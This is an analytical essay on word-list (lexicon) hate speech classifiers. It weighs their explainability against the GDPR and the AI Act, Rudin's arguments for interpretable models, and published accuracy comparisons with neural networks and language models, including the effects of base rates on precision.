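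Article 15 requires companies to report at least once a year on their use of automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and its possible rate of error. Companies can estimate an error rate only by checking a sample of messages against human judgements, so being able to explain every score doesn't help.

### Data protection and the AI Act

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can also demand human intervention and contest the decision. In most moderation cases, the hard question is whether losing a post or some reach is significant enough for the article to apply. The article normally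 doesn't apply if a human reviews the decision, unless the reviewer approves whatever the program flags.

Two courts have applied the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to shadow banning. One day before the judgment on Mekić's contract, the Amsterdam court ordered X to answer his requests under Articles 15 and 22 or pay €4,000 a day, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's note *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, a court in Ghent found that Meta had unlawfully failed to disclose its use of automated decision-making, the logic behind it and its consequences.

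If the developer releases the formula, an operator could disclose a lexicon classifier's logic by sending it to the user with the matched entries and their ratings. For a neural network, the operator could offer only an estimate of the logic, and Rudin has objected that a legal right to an explanation doesn't guarantee an accurate one. When police process data to investigate crimes, a separate 2016 directive applies instead of the GDPR, with its own limits on fully automated decisions.

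The EU's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" uses, most of which are listed in Annex III. The list doesn't include content moderation, and it covers law enforcement only for certain purposes, such as profiling people during an investigation or assessing how likely someone is to offend. A program that ranks posts for a police analyst doesn't clearly fit any of these purposes, but one that combined all of a suspect's scores into a profile might. People affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems have a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which is again more than a highlight contains.

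A pure lexicon classifier may not count as AI under the Act, even if its makers call it Explainable AI. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people. Adding up human ratings of listed words seems to fit that description, though the case is less clear if a program helped expand the list. For tools the Act does cover, an amendment postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for Annex III.

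### What explanations do for the people who get them

Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community and many remove posts without notifying the author. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after their posts were removed. Of these users, 18 per cent accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37 per cent didn't understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again. Some of this difference may be due to the communities, since moderators who explain removals may also be fairer in other ways.

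Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied behaviour rather than opinions in a 2019 paper using 32 million Reddit posts (abstract on the forum page *Transparency in moderation really matters*). They found that many explanations taught users the community's norms. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha summarise the earlier finding that users who get explanations tend to post better contributions in that community afterwards.

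More recent work suggests that the wording matters, and that hateful posts may be the hardest case. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11.8 million removal explanations on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users complied more often after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator, which is mildly encouraging for automated explanations. Repeat violations were less common after messages that gave causal reasons and more common after long messages. The link with length was almost five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems such as being too new to post. Long messages may irritate people, or moderators may write more to the worst offenders. Every user in the data had received some explanation, so the study can't show whether explaining a removal works better than giving no explanation.

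These explanations were messages from moderators or bots, often about a community's norms, and highlighted words might work differently. Zhou and colleagues counted users as compliant if they kept posting at roughly their usual rate without an unusual number of further removals. That measure would also count users as compliant if they learned from a highlight to write "paras1tes" and avoided detection.

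## Why are word lists said to suit high-stakes decisions?

Highlighted words supply only a small part of the reasons that the law requires, but at least one developer makes a much larger claim for them. De Smedt calls the highlighting in his antisemitism detector "a form of Explainable AI (XAI) that is essential for high-stakes decision making". He doesn't argue for this. He adds a footnote to one article, Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which a journal published in 2019. With Rudin's article filling in the steps, the argument would run roughly like this:

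1. Decisions about hate speech have high stakes.
2. When the stakes are high, an explanation should show what the model actually computed.
3. Post-hoc explanations of a neural network can't guarantee this, whereas a lexicon classifier's highlights can.
4. Using a lexicon instead of a network costs little or no accuracy.

Anyone who accepts all four has a good reason to choose the lexicon. But Rudin writes about criminal justice, medicine and credit, and never discusses hate speech or lexicons, so defenders of lexicons still have to show that her reasons apply to hate speech moderation.

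De Smedt and colleagues had earlier recommended a different approach. In 2018 they got their best results with deep learning but worried about the legal problems of decisions that are hard to explain. They suggested keeping the best classifier and adding explanatory tools, including a keyword dictionary that highlights words for moderators. This is clearly the kind of arrangement Rudin warns against, because the network would make the decision and a separate dictionary would choose the words to highlight. In the 2021 detector the lexicon does both, so the highlights show the words the decision was based on, but the detector loses any accuracy a network would have added.

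### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's central objection is that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the black-box model it explains. She uses the term for a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it in place of the black box. So as long as they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. If the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

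Even a second model that always agrees with the first may not explain it, because it can produce the same answers using different information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin thinks this was a mistake. Age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can produce similar scores to one that uses only age and criminal record.

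Many explanations also leave out too much. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that mattered to a network's output. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for a photo of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps show where the relevant pixels are but not how the network used them. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare this to an estate agent who says only that a price depends on the roof and the backyard.

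Rudin also argues that interpretable models make it easier to take outside information into account. COMPAS, for example, ignores how serious the current crime is, so the judge has to factor it in without knowing how much it should change the score. A lexicon makes such adjustments easy. Suppose a reviewer of message A ("A horde of parasites is crossing the border") learns that the author was writing about ticks. The reviewer can strike out "parasites" and recalculate, and under the product rule the score falls from 0.94 to 0.5. If a network had produced the 0.94, the reviewer would have to guess how much to lower it.

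Rudin also worries about errors in complicated systems. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, more than half of all questionnaires will contain an error. A lexicon classifier takes the message itself as input, so nobody has to enter data by hand. But if 1 per cent of the ratings in a list of 2,000 entries are wrong, 20 entries will distort the score of any message that contains one of them. People can at least find these errors by reading the list.

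### How high are the stakes?

By high-stakes decisions, Rudin means those that deeply affect people's lives, such as parole. A police decision to investigate someone for a post is one, but reporting a monthly toxicity average is not. De Smedt's wording shifts between the two, since in his abstract he promises support for "high-level" decisions rather than high-stakes ones. A minister who reads that antisemitism has doubled on some platform may make a high-level decision, but will probably never see a highlighted message and needs to know how often the count is wrong.

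Rudin and colleagues also list cases in which interpretability is probably unnecessary, including decisions that people can verify or modify afterwards. Their example is a program that outlines the chambers of the heart on a scan. Moderation with a human reviewer looks rather similar, because the reviewer can read a post and apply the rule to it without knowing why the program flagged it. By contrast, nobody can check a prediction of reoffending by looking at the prisoner. More careful human review therefore weakens the case for an interpretable model. This is a problem for De Smedt's claim, because he presents his detector as support for human decision-makers.

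The exemption doesn't apply where software removes posts by itself, and it hardly applies where reviewers have a few seconds per post and approve nearly every flag. Rudin's argument still mostly holds in those settings.

### Does a highlight show what the program computed?

De Smedt's claim is about the highlighting, but Rudin's argument supports a stricter standard, that people can follow the whole calculation. A highlight alone is a saliency map for text. It shows the reviewer where the score came from, but not how the program calculated it. The husky problem can occur here too, because an entry in Textgain's lexicon can have several labels. If "parasites" were labelled as both dehumanisation and violence, the highlights for the two categories would be identical.

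A developer can fix this by showing the ratings and the calculation, but that doesn't happen automatically. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that calling a method inherently interpretable "is merely a claim that needs to be verified". Verifying this claim for a lexicon requires the list and the formula.

Textgain's accounts of its systems don't include the formula. This matters because Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is either too complicated for anyone to understand or proprietary. Her main example, COMPAS, seems to be a black box only because it is proprietary. Experts designed it from surveys without machine learning, and she thinks people could understand it if the company published it. An unpublished lexicon with expert ratings is about as similar to COMPAS as a hate speech detector can be, though it is somewhat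 less opaque because every highlighted message reveals a few entries. Customers may also see more than outsiders do, including the people whose posts are flagged.

Developers have a reason to keep a word list secret, since people who know it can evade it. Rudin replies that if people can game a system, its designers probably measured the wrong thing, because improving a credit score ought to mean becoming a better borrower. By her standard, a word list measures the wrong thing, since someone who writes "paras1tes" gets a lower score without being any less hateful. Publishing the list means accepting some evasion, but Rudin's argument doesn't support keeping it secret. A reasonable compromise would be to show auditors and courts everything, and to show each author the formula and the matched entries with their ratings.

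### Does a lexicon cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. She is most confident of this for structured data with meaningful features, such as age or the number of past offences. One of her examples is a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. Its error rates on data from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS.

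Rudin and colleagues group text with images and sound as "raw" data, in which a single word or pixel "is not useful on its own", and they accept that neural networks currently have the advantage on such data. In their guide to techniques, they recommend scoring systems for tables of data, but for text they suggest interpretable neural networks or methods that compare a new case with known ones. They say that interpretable networks lose no accuracy, but the evidence they cite comes mostly from image recognition.

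The networks may be ahead partly because more work has gone into them. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out that companies prefer general-purpose models and think about interpretability later, so researchers who build interpretable models are always catching up. That is a good reason to fund such research, but it doesn't help an operator choosing a tool today.

Defenders of lexicons can also reply that a listed expression is more meaningful than raw data. "Filthy Jew" is useful on its own, and an entry with a rating and a category is a meaningful feature in Rudin's sense. Some support comes from her own work, in which she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid from messy records that included free-text trouble tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from interpreting the results and reprocessing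 the data, and the most accurate models were sparse and used features the team had developed this way. A lexicon's developer can work similarly, for instance by noticing that "dogs" keeps matching posts about pets, but highlights can't reveal hateful messages that match no entry.

Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. Suppose the best model for a task has an error rate of 10 per cent, and consider all the models with error rates of up to 11 per cent. She calls such a collection the Rashomon set. If it is large and its members differ a lot, some of them are probably simple. She offers this as a theory that still needs confirming. Even if it is confirmed, it would give word lists only limited support, because a simple model that is nearly as accurate as the best network needn't be the list that two annotators rated.

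So someone has to test the list. De Smedt's report compares the detector's results across platforms, but not with human judgements or another classifier's results. The detector classified fewer than 0.1 per cent of random Twitter and Facebook posts from 2015 as antisemitic, compared with 15 per cent of posts on 8chan, an unmoderated forum. This ranking is plausible, but a detector that missed half of the antisemitic posts on every platform would produce the same ranking.

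Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions, but only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are. Neither rule would make anyone use a less accurate word list. It would be fair to apply the weaker rule in reverse too, so that anyone selling a lexicon has to report how well a neural network does on the same messages.

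### Can people follow a list of thousands of entries?

A lexicon classifier resembles the scoring systems that Rudin recommends, in which a person adds up a few points. Rudin and colleagues reproduce one for sleep apnoea. A patient gets 4 points for being at least 60 years old, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30 and another 2 if it is at least 40, and loses 6 for being female. Anyone with more than 1 point screens positive and may need a test.

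That system has five items, while De Smedt's lexicon has more than 2,000. Rudin wants scoring systems to be sparse, partly because people can handle only about seven things at once, and she wants an algorithm to choose the items and the points. In its simplest form, the algorithm looks for the model with the lowest value of

share of examples misclassified + λ × number of items

Here λ is the increase in the error rate that one would accept to have one fewer item. If λ is 0.01, each item has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Take 1,000 messages of which 100 are hateful. An empty list flags nothing and misclassifies 10 per cent of them, so the best list can have at most ten items. A list of 2,000 items could be optimal only if λ were 0.00005 or less, which would give length very little weight. Rudin and colleagues do say that sparser models aren't always more interpretable,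 and a ten-word list for detecting hate speech would be useless.

How the points are set may matter more than the number of entries. Rudin says that doctors have designed hundreds of scoring systems by hand but find it hard to make them accurate. One of her collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding before using an algorithm. Textgain's annotators face an additional problem because they rate how toxic an expression is, not how well it separates hateful messages from harmless ones. A developer could keep the entries and learn their points from labelled messages, which would be closer to what Rudin recommends.

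Learned models can become outdated, even when they are easy to read. De Smedt and colleagues trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to tell left-wing from right-wing tweets. It classified any tweet with "#libtard" as right-wing unless the tweet also contained one of three hashtags used against Trump. The rule is easy to follow, but the team warned that the tree might soon be outdated because popular hashtags change all the time.

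The length of the list matters much less for a single decision. In an appendix, Rudin describes models that would take several pages to write out, but whose individual decisions each have a short explanation. A bank might have hundreds of grounds for refusing a loan, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high share of overdue accounts. Since one ground is enough for a refusal, the bank needs to tell the customer only that one. Likewise, message A matches two entries, and its author can ignore the thousands of others.

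This reply works well for someone whose message was flagged, but it helps other people less. Rudin assumes that the bank has to justify refusals but not approvals. In moderation, the target of a post that stayed up may also want an explanation, and the only one available is that nothing on a very long list matched strongly enough. Auditors who want to know whether the list protects Muslims as well as it protects Jews have to read all of it.

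### Rudin's critics

Most of the published criticism concerns Rudin's view that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" and are therefore unfit for serious decisions. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law assumes that particles don't interact, which works at low pressure because their interactions make almost no difference there. But a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, which unfairly shifted the blame from motorways to farms. Sullivan therefore judges an explanation by whether it distorts something that made a difference. By this standard, a highlight could omit a word with a negligible effect, but it would be unacceptable to mark "parasites" when the score was due to "border".

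This is a better standard than perfect fidelity, but Sullivan finds that the leading methods commonly fail to meet it, both those that estimate the importance of each feature and those that look for a small change that would reverse the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), by Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, had already argued that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable and where it breaks down, and that developers of explanation methods generally avoided testing this.

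*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends post-hoc methods for scientific research, where even an imperfect explanation can suggest a hypothesis to test. The defence excludes proprietary systems and is hard to extend to moderation, because nobody runs an experiment to check whether the explanation for a removed post was right. Oh also cites mathematical results that support Rudin's position. For most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both interpretable and faithful is computationally intractable. Some popular feature-importance methods can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a network behaves.

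Other critics think that accuracy should come before explanation. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, says they compare programs to drugs, which doctors prescribe without fully understanding the mechanism if trials show that they work. He replies that a program's performance transfers less reliably than a drug's. Some networks that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays, for example, relied on text markers in the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Grote therefore prefers interpretable designs, but he doubts that very simple models are feasible in medicine and favours neural networks with interpretable components. He also observes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new data. Word lists show that it is not sufficient, since a list that everyone can read will still miss new slang.

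The comparison with drugs is also weak in moderation because patients mostly want to get better, whereas a person whose post is removed is legally entitled to reasons. If a platform says that its classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, that person still doesn't know whether their post was among the other 5 per cent.

However, explanations aren't the only way to hold an operator to account. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) denies that we must choose between explaining AI systems to their users and accepting completely unaccountable black boxes. A platform that publishes audited error rates and has people decide appeals is accountable to some degree, even if its classifier is opaque. This is a stronger objection to the word "essential" in De Smedt's claim than any doubt about lexicons.

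Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a reliable scientific model, even with a faithful explanation of it, is not enough to justify a claim about how the world works. At most, the two support hypotheses that need outside evidence. The same seems true of a lexicon, since a faithful highlight on "parasites" doesn't establish that the writer meant people.

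### Practical reasons for using a list

Some of the best reasons for using word lists apply regardless of the choice between interpretable models and explained ones. One is that people can dispute individual entries. If a community thinks a rating of 3 is too high for some term, it can object, and the developer can change the rating for all future messages without affecting messages that don't contain the term. Correcting a neural network usually involves collecting examples and retraining it, which may shift other scores too. Rudin and colleagues also point out that interpretability makes it possible to distrust a model as well as trust it. For example, a reviewer who sees the word for "sister" in red can dismiss the flag immediately.

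Quick corrections are particularly useful when a word list is used in a new setting. De Smedt and colleagues applied existing sentiment dictionaries, which rate words as positive or negative, to tweets about South Africa. Many of these dictionaries gave "apartheid" a negative score, so a tweet that neutrally explained a town's history was rated negative. Anyone who sees the matched word can spot this error, and changing one entry fixes it.

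Adding a word is just as fast. While collecting Dutch tweets in 2017 and 2018, De Smedt and colleagues noticed "kansparel", roughly "pearl of opportunity", spreading as a sarcastic word for an immigrant. A developer can add such a word the day someone notices it, well before there are enough examples to train a classifier.

Word lists also run quickly and take little work to prepare. De Smedt says that his system processes thousands of messages in minutes, although small learned classifiers are fast too. The larger advantage of lists is that they need less labelled data. For French, De Smedt and colleagues had several annotators label more than 10,000 Facebook posts for racism. For Dutch, they labelled about half as many, the annotators agreed less often, and the classifier's precision was only 39 per cent. In a language with few speakers, there may be no labelled posts, but two native speakers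 can still rate a few hundred expressions. Large language models have probably reduced this advantage, since they can work in many languages without a labelled collection for each.

Word lists can still be biased, although Palomino and colleagues call them "not susceptible to algorithmic bias" and free from the limits of training data. Their own list started from words that annotators had marked, so it reflected those annotators' opinions, and the team had to delete words such as "mistake" by hand. Outsiders can't make such corrections if they aren't allowed to read the list.

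## How accurate are word lists compared with learned models?

Anyone who prefers a word list to a neural network is assuming that errors in the list don't cause many wrong flags. Checking this requires running the list on messages that people have already judged, and ideally running a learned model (a program that works out from labelled examples which features go with hate) on the same messages. Textgain's 2021 report on its antisemitism detector describes a different kind of test.

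### Textgain's test on five sets of messages

De Smedt ran the detector on five sets of English messages from places where he expected different levels of antisemitism. Two of the sets contain tweets about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory about a secret elite, so they aren't typical of Twitter.

| Messages | Number | Average toxicity (0 to 100) | Antisemitic | Violent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
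| Twitter and Facebook, 2015, random | 100,000 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twitter, early 2021, QAnon | 100,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Twitter, late 2020, QAnon | 100,000 | 10 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Gab, 2020, random | 10,000 | 15 | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| 8chan, 2020, random | 100,000 | 30 | 15.0% | 8.5% |

The results for Gab are uncertain because De Smedt's table lists 7.5 per cent antisemitic posts and an average toxicity of 15, but his text gives 8.5 per cent and 20. Gab ranks fourth with either set of figures.

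The order is what one would expect, and De Smedt concludes that the system can "correctly identify hubs with less or more anti-Semitic content". But a poor detector can put platforms in the right order too. Let h be the share of messages that are hateful, r the recall, and f the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the program flags. Then

share flagged = r × h + f × (1 − h)

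If a detector catches the same share of hateful messages on every platform, and wrongly flags a smaller share of harmless ones that is also the same everywhere, it flags more messages on platforms with more hate. For example, a detector that catches half of the hateful messages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones will flag 5.45 per cent of messages on a platform where 1 per cent are hateful, and 14 per cent where 20 per cent are. It ranks the two platforms correctly, but more than nine in ten of its flags on the less hateful one are wrong. De Smedt gives neither precision nor recall, so his results don't show how often his detector classifies individual messages correctly.

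The detector flagged fewer than 0.1 per cent of the 2015 posts, so its false positive rate on random posts can't have been much higher. That is low, but random posts rarely mention Jews, and the rate is probably higher where people discuss the subjects on the list. De Smedt's example keywords include "Soros" and "Rothschild", and somebody who defends George Soros against a conspiracy theory will also use his name.

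The fall from 3 to 0.5 per cent in the QAnon tweets shows why recall matters even for tracking a trend. De Smedt offers two explanations. Twitter had suspended about 70,000 QAnon accounts after the Capitol riot, and the remaining followers seemed to disguise their language or move to other platforms. If they disguised their language, the detector's recall fell, and the 0.5 per cent figure may be too low.

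### Comparisons from 2017 to 2024

The best-known test of a hate speech lexicon found that most tweets containing its terms were not hateful. In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people labelled each of about 25,000 tweets. Most of a tweet's labellers judged it hateful in only 5 per cent of cases, and all of them did in 1.3 per cent. About three quarters of the tweets were judged offensive but not hateful. Many of the rest were harmless tweets containing listed words such as "bird" and "charlie".

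A program that flagged every match would therefore have had a precision of 5 per cent. Its recall is unknown, because the sample contained only tweets with a listed term. Davidson and colleagues then trained a model on the labelled tweets, which reached a precision of 44 per cent and a recall of 61 per cent for hate speech. To find one hateful tweet, a reviewer would have to read 20 matches from the list on average, but only two or three of the model's flags. However, the model would miss 39 per cent of the hateful tweets that the list had found. The model had an F1 of 0.90 across all three categories, but it performed much worse on hate speech, the category that matters most.

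Hatebase is a weak word list, though, so its poor results are little evidence against a list that experts have rated entry by entry. When Wiegand and colleagues tested Hatebase across their four collections of comments, it did no better than labeling every comment harmless in ten of the twelve pairings of training and test collections. They blame its small number of single words and its ambiguous entries, such as "pancake" and "Pepsi". Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a lexicon to choose a small, precise one over a large one with higher recall.

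The early learned models had much better reported scores than word lists. In 2018, De Smedt and colleagues in Antwerp trained models that split each message into overlapping sequences of three letters, so that "filthy" becomes "fil", "ilt", "lth" and "thy". A misspelled word still shares most of its sequences with the correct one. Precision and recall were between 82 and 93 per cent for jihadist tweets, German far-right tweets, racist French posts and posts by incels, though the Dutch model did far worse. A neural network reached about 95 per cent on the incel posts. For German, the learned model had an F1 of 84 per cent, against 75 for a dictionary the team had expanded with word embeddings.

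These tests were probably too easy. The team took the jihadist and German far-right tweets from hand-picked accounts, and the comparison tweets from people such as journalists, imams and politicians. It compared the incel forum posts with Wikipedia paragraphs and random tweets. A model can do well on such a test by recognising what incels talk about, without learning to recognise hatred of women. De Smedt and colleagues warned that models may memorise their training examples and that error rates would cause problems "in the wild".

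To measure how large this problem is, Wiegand and colleagues compared their list of 2,989 abusive words with several learned models, including one that used a large set of features from earlier work by Yahoo researchers. A small program learned from labelled comments how much weight to give each word on the list, so the list was not a pure lexicon classifier. The scores below are F1 values averaged over abusive and harmless comments. A program that calls everything harmless scores between 40 and 47.

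| Comments from | List, same collection | Yahoo features, same collection | List, other collections | Yahoo features, other collections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Usenet | 76 | 82 | 72 | 60 |
| Various sources | 65 | 78 | 64 | 57 |
| Twitter | 64 | 84 | 62 | 57 |
| Wikipedia | 78 | 90 | 72 | 58 |

The learned model did much better than the word list when its training and test comments came from the same collection, but worse in every test where they came from different ones. One reason is that many sexist tweets in the Twitter collection were about sport. The word "football" occurred 90 times there, and 95 per cent of the tweets containing it were abusive, so a model trained on that collection would treat "football" as a sign of abuse, while a list of abusive words would not.

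This is the strongest evidence for lexicons, and it applies to a common situation, since operators often have no labelled messages from their own platforms. But the learned models of 2018 were trained on far less text than today's language models, so newer models should do better on unfamiliar comments. The list also did well mainly on explicit abuse. Many abusive comments in the Twitter and mixed-source collections contained no abusive words. When Wiegand and colleagues removed those comments from the tests, the list's average score rose from 62 to 73 on the Twitter collection and from 64 to 80 on the mixed-source one.

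One way to improve on a word list is to write rules about how words relate to each other. In *Offensive Text Detection Across Languages and Datasets Using Rule-based and Hybrid Methods*, Gémes, Kovács and Recski used one program to turn each sentence into a graph of concepts and their relations, and another to suggest patterns that were common in offensive posts. The researchers then chose which patterns to keep. In their training data, the word "shame" occurred in more than 200 offensive posts and 43 harmless ones. A rule that required the target of the shame to be a person, the media, a party or something similar matched 103 offensive posts and only 8 harmless ones. The rule was more precise than the word alone, but it missed about half of the offensive posts containing "shame".

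The complete rule systems showed the same trade-off when the researchers compared them with BERT, a neural language model from 2018, on five sets of English and German posts. The rules did best on English tweets from a 2020 competition, with 95 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall, while BERT had about 90 per cent on both. On German Facebook comments from late 2020, the rules had only 10 per cent recall, and their precision was 65 per cent compared with BERT's 73, although Gémes and colleagues write that their rules had the highest precision on every set. The rules were more precise than BERT on the other four sets, and a person can read every rule.

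An operator may also want a list in order to miss as little hate speech as possible. In *The Constant in HATE*, Tufa, Markov and Vossen (2024) looked for Reddit discussions that might contain hate speech, which they planned to study further. They merged five lexicons and flagged any comment with at least one listed word. In samples from five languages, the merged list caught 53 per cent of the toxic comments, while Perspective caught 8 per cent. The list's precision was 17 per cent and Perspective's was 35 per cent.

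The merged list's higher recall is partly due to how many comments it flagged. It flagged about 40 per cent of all comments, and picking that many at random would have caught about 40 per cent of the toxic ones. About 13 per cent of the comments in the samples were toxic, so a flagged comment was only slightly more likely to be toxic than one picked at random.

Tufa and colleagues also tested GPT-4 and reported a precision and a recall of 8 per cent, but these figures seem to have been miscalculated. GPT-4's precision equals its recall in each of the five languages. That would happen only if it flagged as many comments as the annotators did in every language, which seems unlikely.

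### Word scores and language models in 2025

Sariyanto, Ulucan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Explainable Hate Speech Detection* that simple word scores can compete with GPT models. They used a lexicon that rates ordinary English words for how pleasant they are, how much excitement they convey and how much control they imply. Their program calculates a weighted sum of the three ratings for each word, then averages these sums over the message. The simplest version labels a message as hate speech if the average is negative.

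The paper's own results don't support that claim on three of the five test sets. The table compares F1 scores for the best version of the word-score program, GPT-4o, and a program that flags every message. The F1 score for flagging every message can be calculated from the number of hateful messages in each set.

| Test set | Flag everything | Best word-score version | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
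| HateCheck | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| DynaHate | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| MLMA | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.87 |

On all three datasets, the word scores did worse than flagging every message. GPT-4o did too on MLMA, where 88 per cent of the messages count as hateful, so F1 is barely informative there. The word scores beat GPT-4o on the other two datasets. One of these was the collection by Davidson and colleagues, but Sariyanto and colleagues counted its merely offensive tweets as hateful, which penalises a model that distinguishes the two. They also admit that their program may flag messages that are only sad or frustrated.

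Lists may be more useful in languages with little training data. In the study by Tufa and colleagues, the merged list caught 24 per cent of the toxic Arabic comments, while Perspective and GPT-4 caught none. In Turkish, which Perspective didn't support, the list caught 61 per cent and GPT-4 caught 12 per cent.

More recent evidence comes from a related task, rewriting toxic sentences politely. Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* that dictionaries work best for languages such as Tatar. The competition scored rewrites from 0 to 1 on politeness, fluency and preserved meaning combined. Deleting the listed words from Tatar sentences scored 0.573, compared with 0.510 for leaving the sentences unchanged and 0.580 for the competition's baseline system. The best result, 0.617, came from deleting the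 listed words and then having a language model rewrite the sentence. The dictionary helped, but mostly as an addition to a model, and these scores don't measure how well it would detect hate.

For antisemitism, the closest test to Textgain's task is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025). It tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17 per cent of the tweets antisemitic. The best prompt told the model to look for sarcasm and quotations, to check whether the author was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and to apply a widely adopted definition. With this prompt and a majority vote over 30 runs, Llama 3.1 70B had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.29 for flagging every tweet.

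An F1 of 0.66 still means many errors, including some of the kind people associate with word lists. The models flagged news reports and quotations, a typo that turned "likes" into a slur, and the name Kiké. But these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then, so the result is better read as a minimum for current models. It also can't be compared with the accuracy of Textgain's lexicon, because De Smedt didn't publish a score for it. Textgain could quickly make that comparison possible by running its detector on the same tweets.

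### When hateful messages are rare

All these test sets contain far more hate than an ordinary platform does, and precision falls when hateful messages are rarer. Suppose an operator checks 100,000 messages, of which 1 per cent are hateful, with a program that has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent:

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
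| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 800 out of 5,750, or 14 per cent. In the earlier notation,

precision = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

On a test set that is half hateful, the same program would have a precision of 94 per cent.

A system's precision depends on how common offensive tweets are. Gémes and colleagues report 95 per cent precision for their rules on a set in which about half of the tweets were offensive, and they suggest that moderators might prefer such a transparent system to a slightly better neural network. The rules wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the harmless tweets. If only 1 per cent of tweets were offensive and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 17 per cent. It might be somewhat higher in practice, because the organisers used a classifier to select the tweets, and random tweets are probably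 easier to recognise as harmless.

It is realistic to assume that one per cent of posts are hateful. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had annotators label 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7 per cent were hateful. The team tested public learned models using average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random ranking would score about 0.7 per cent. The models averaged 9.4 per cent, compared with 40 per cent on academic test sets and 87 per cent on HateCheck. GPT-4o's excellent result on HateCheck therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on a real platform.

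The team tested two small language models from 2024, which Perspective usually beat, but didn't test GPT-4o or any other large model. It didn't test a lexicon either, but one of the main problems it found would affect lexicons at least as much. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, nearly a third were offensive but not hateful, probably because both kinds of tweet contain swear words.

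### Monitoring platforms and punishing individuals

A monitoring body can live with many wrong flags if it knows how many there are. In the example above, the program flags 5.75 per cent of messages although only 1 per cent are hateful. Rearranging the formula for the share flagged gives a correction:

h = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Here that is 0.0075 / 0.75, or 1 per cent. But the correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If the false positive rate were really 4 per cent, the same flags would imply that 2.3 per cent of messages are hateful.

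Without a correction, even trends are misleading. If the share of hateful messages doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, the share the program flags rises from 5.75 to 6.5 per cent, an increase of only 13 per cent. A news story that makes people use more of the listed words could cause the same increase. A monitoring body should therefore have people regularly label a random sample of messages, including messages that the program didn't flag.

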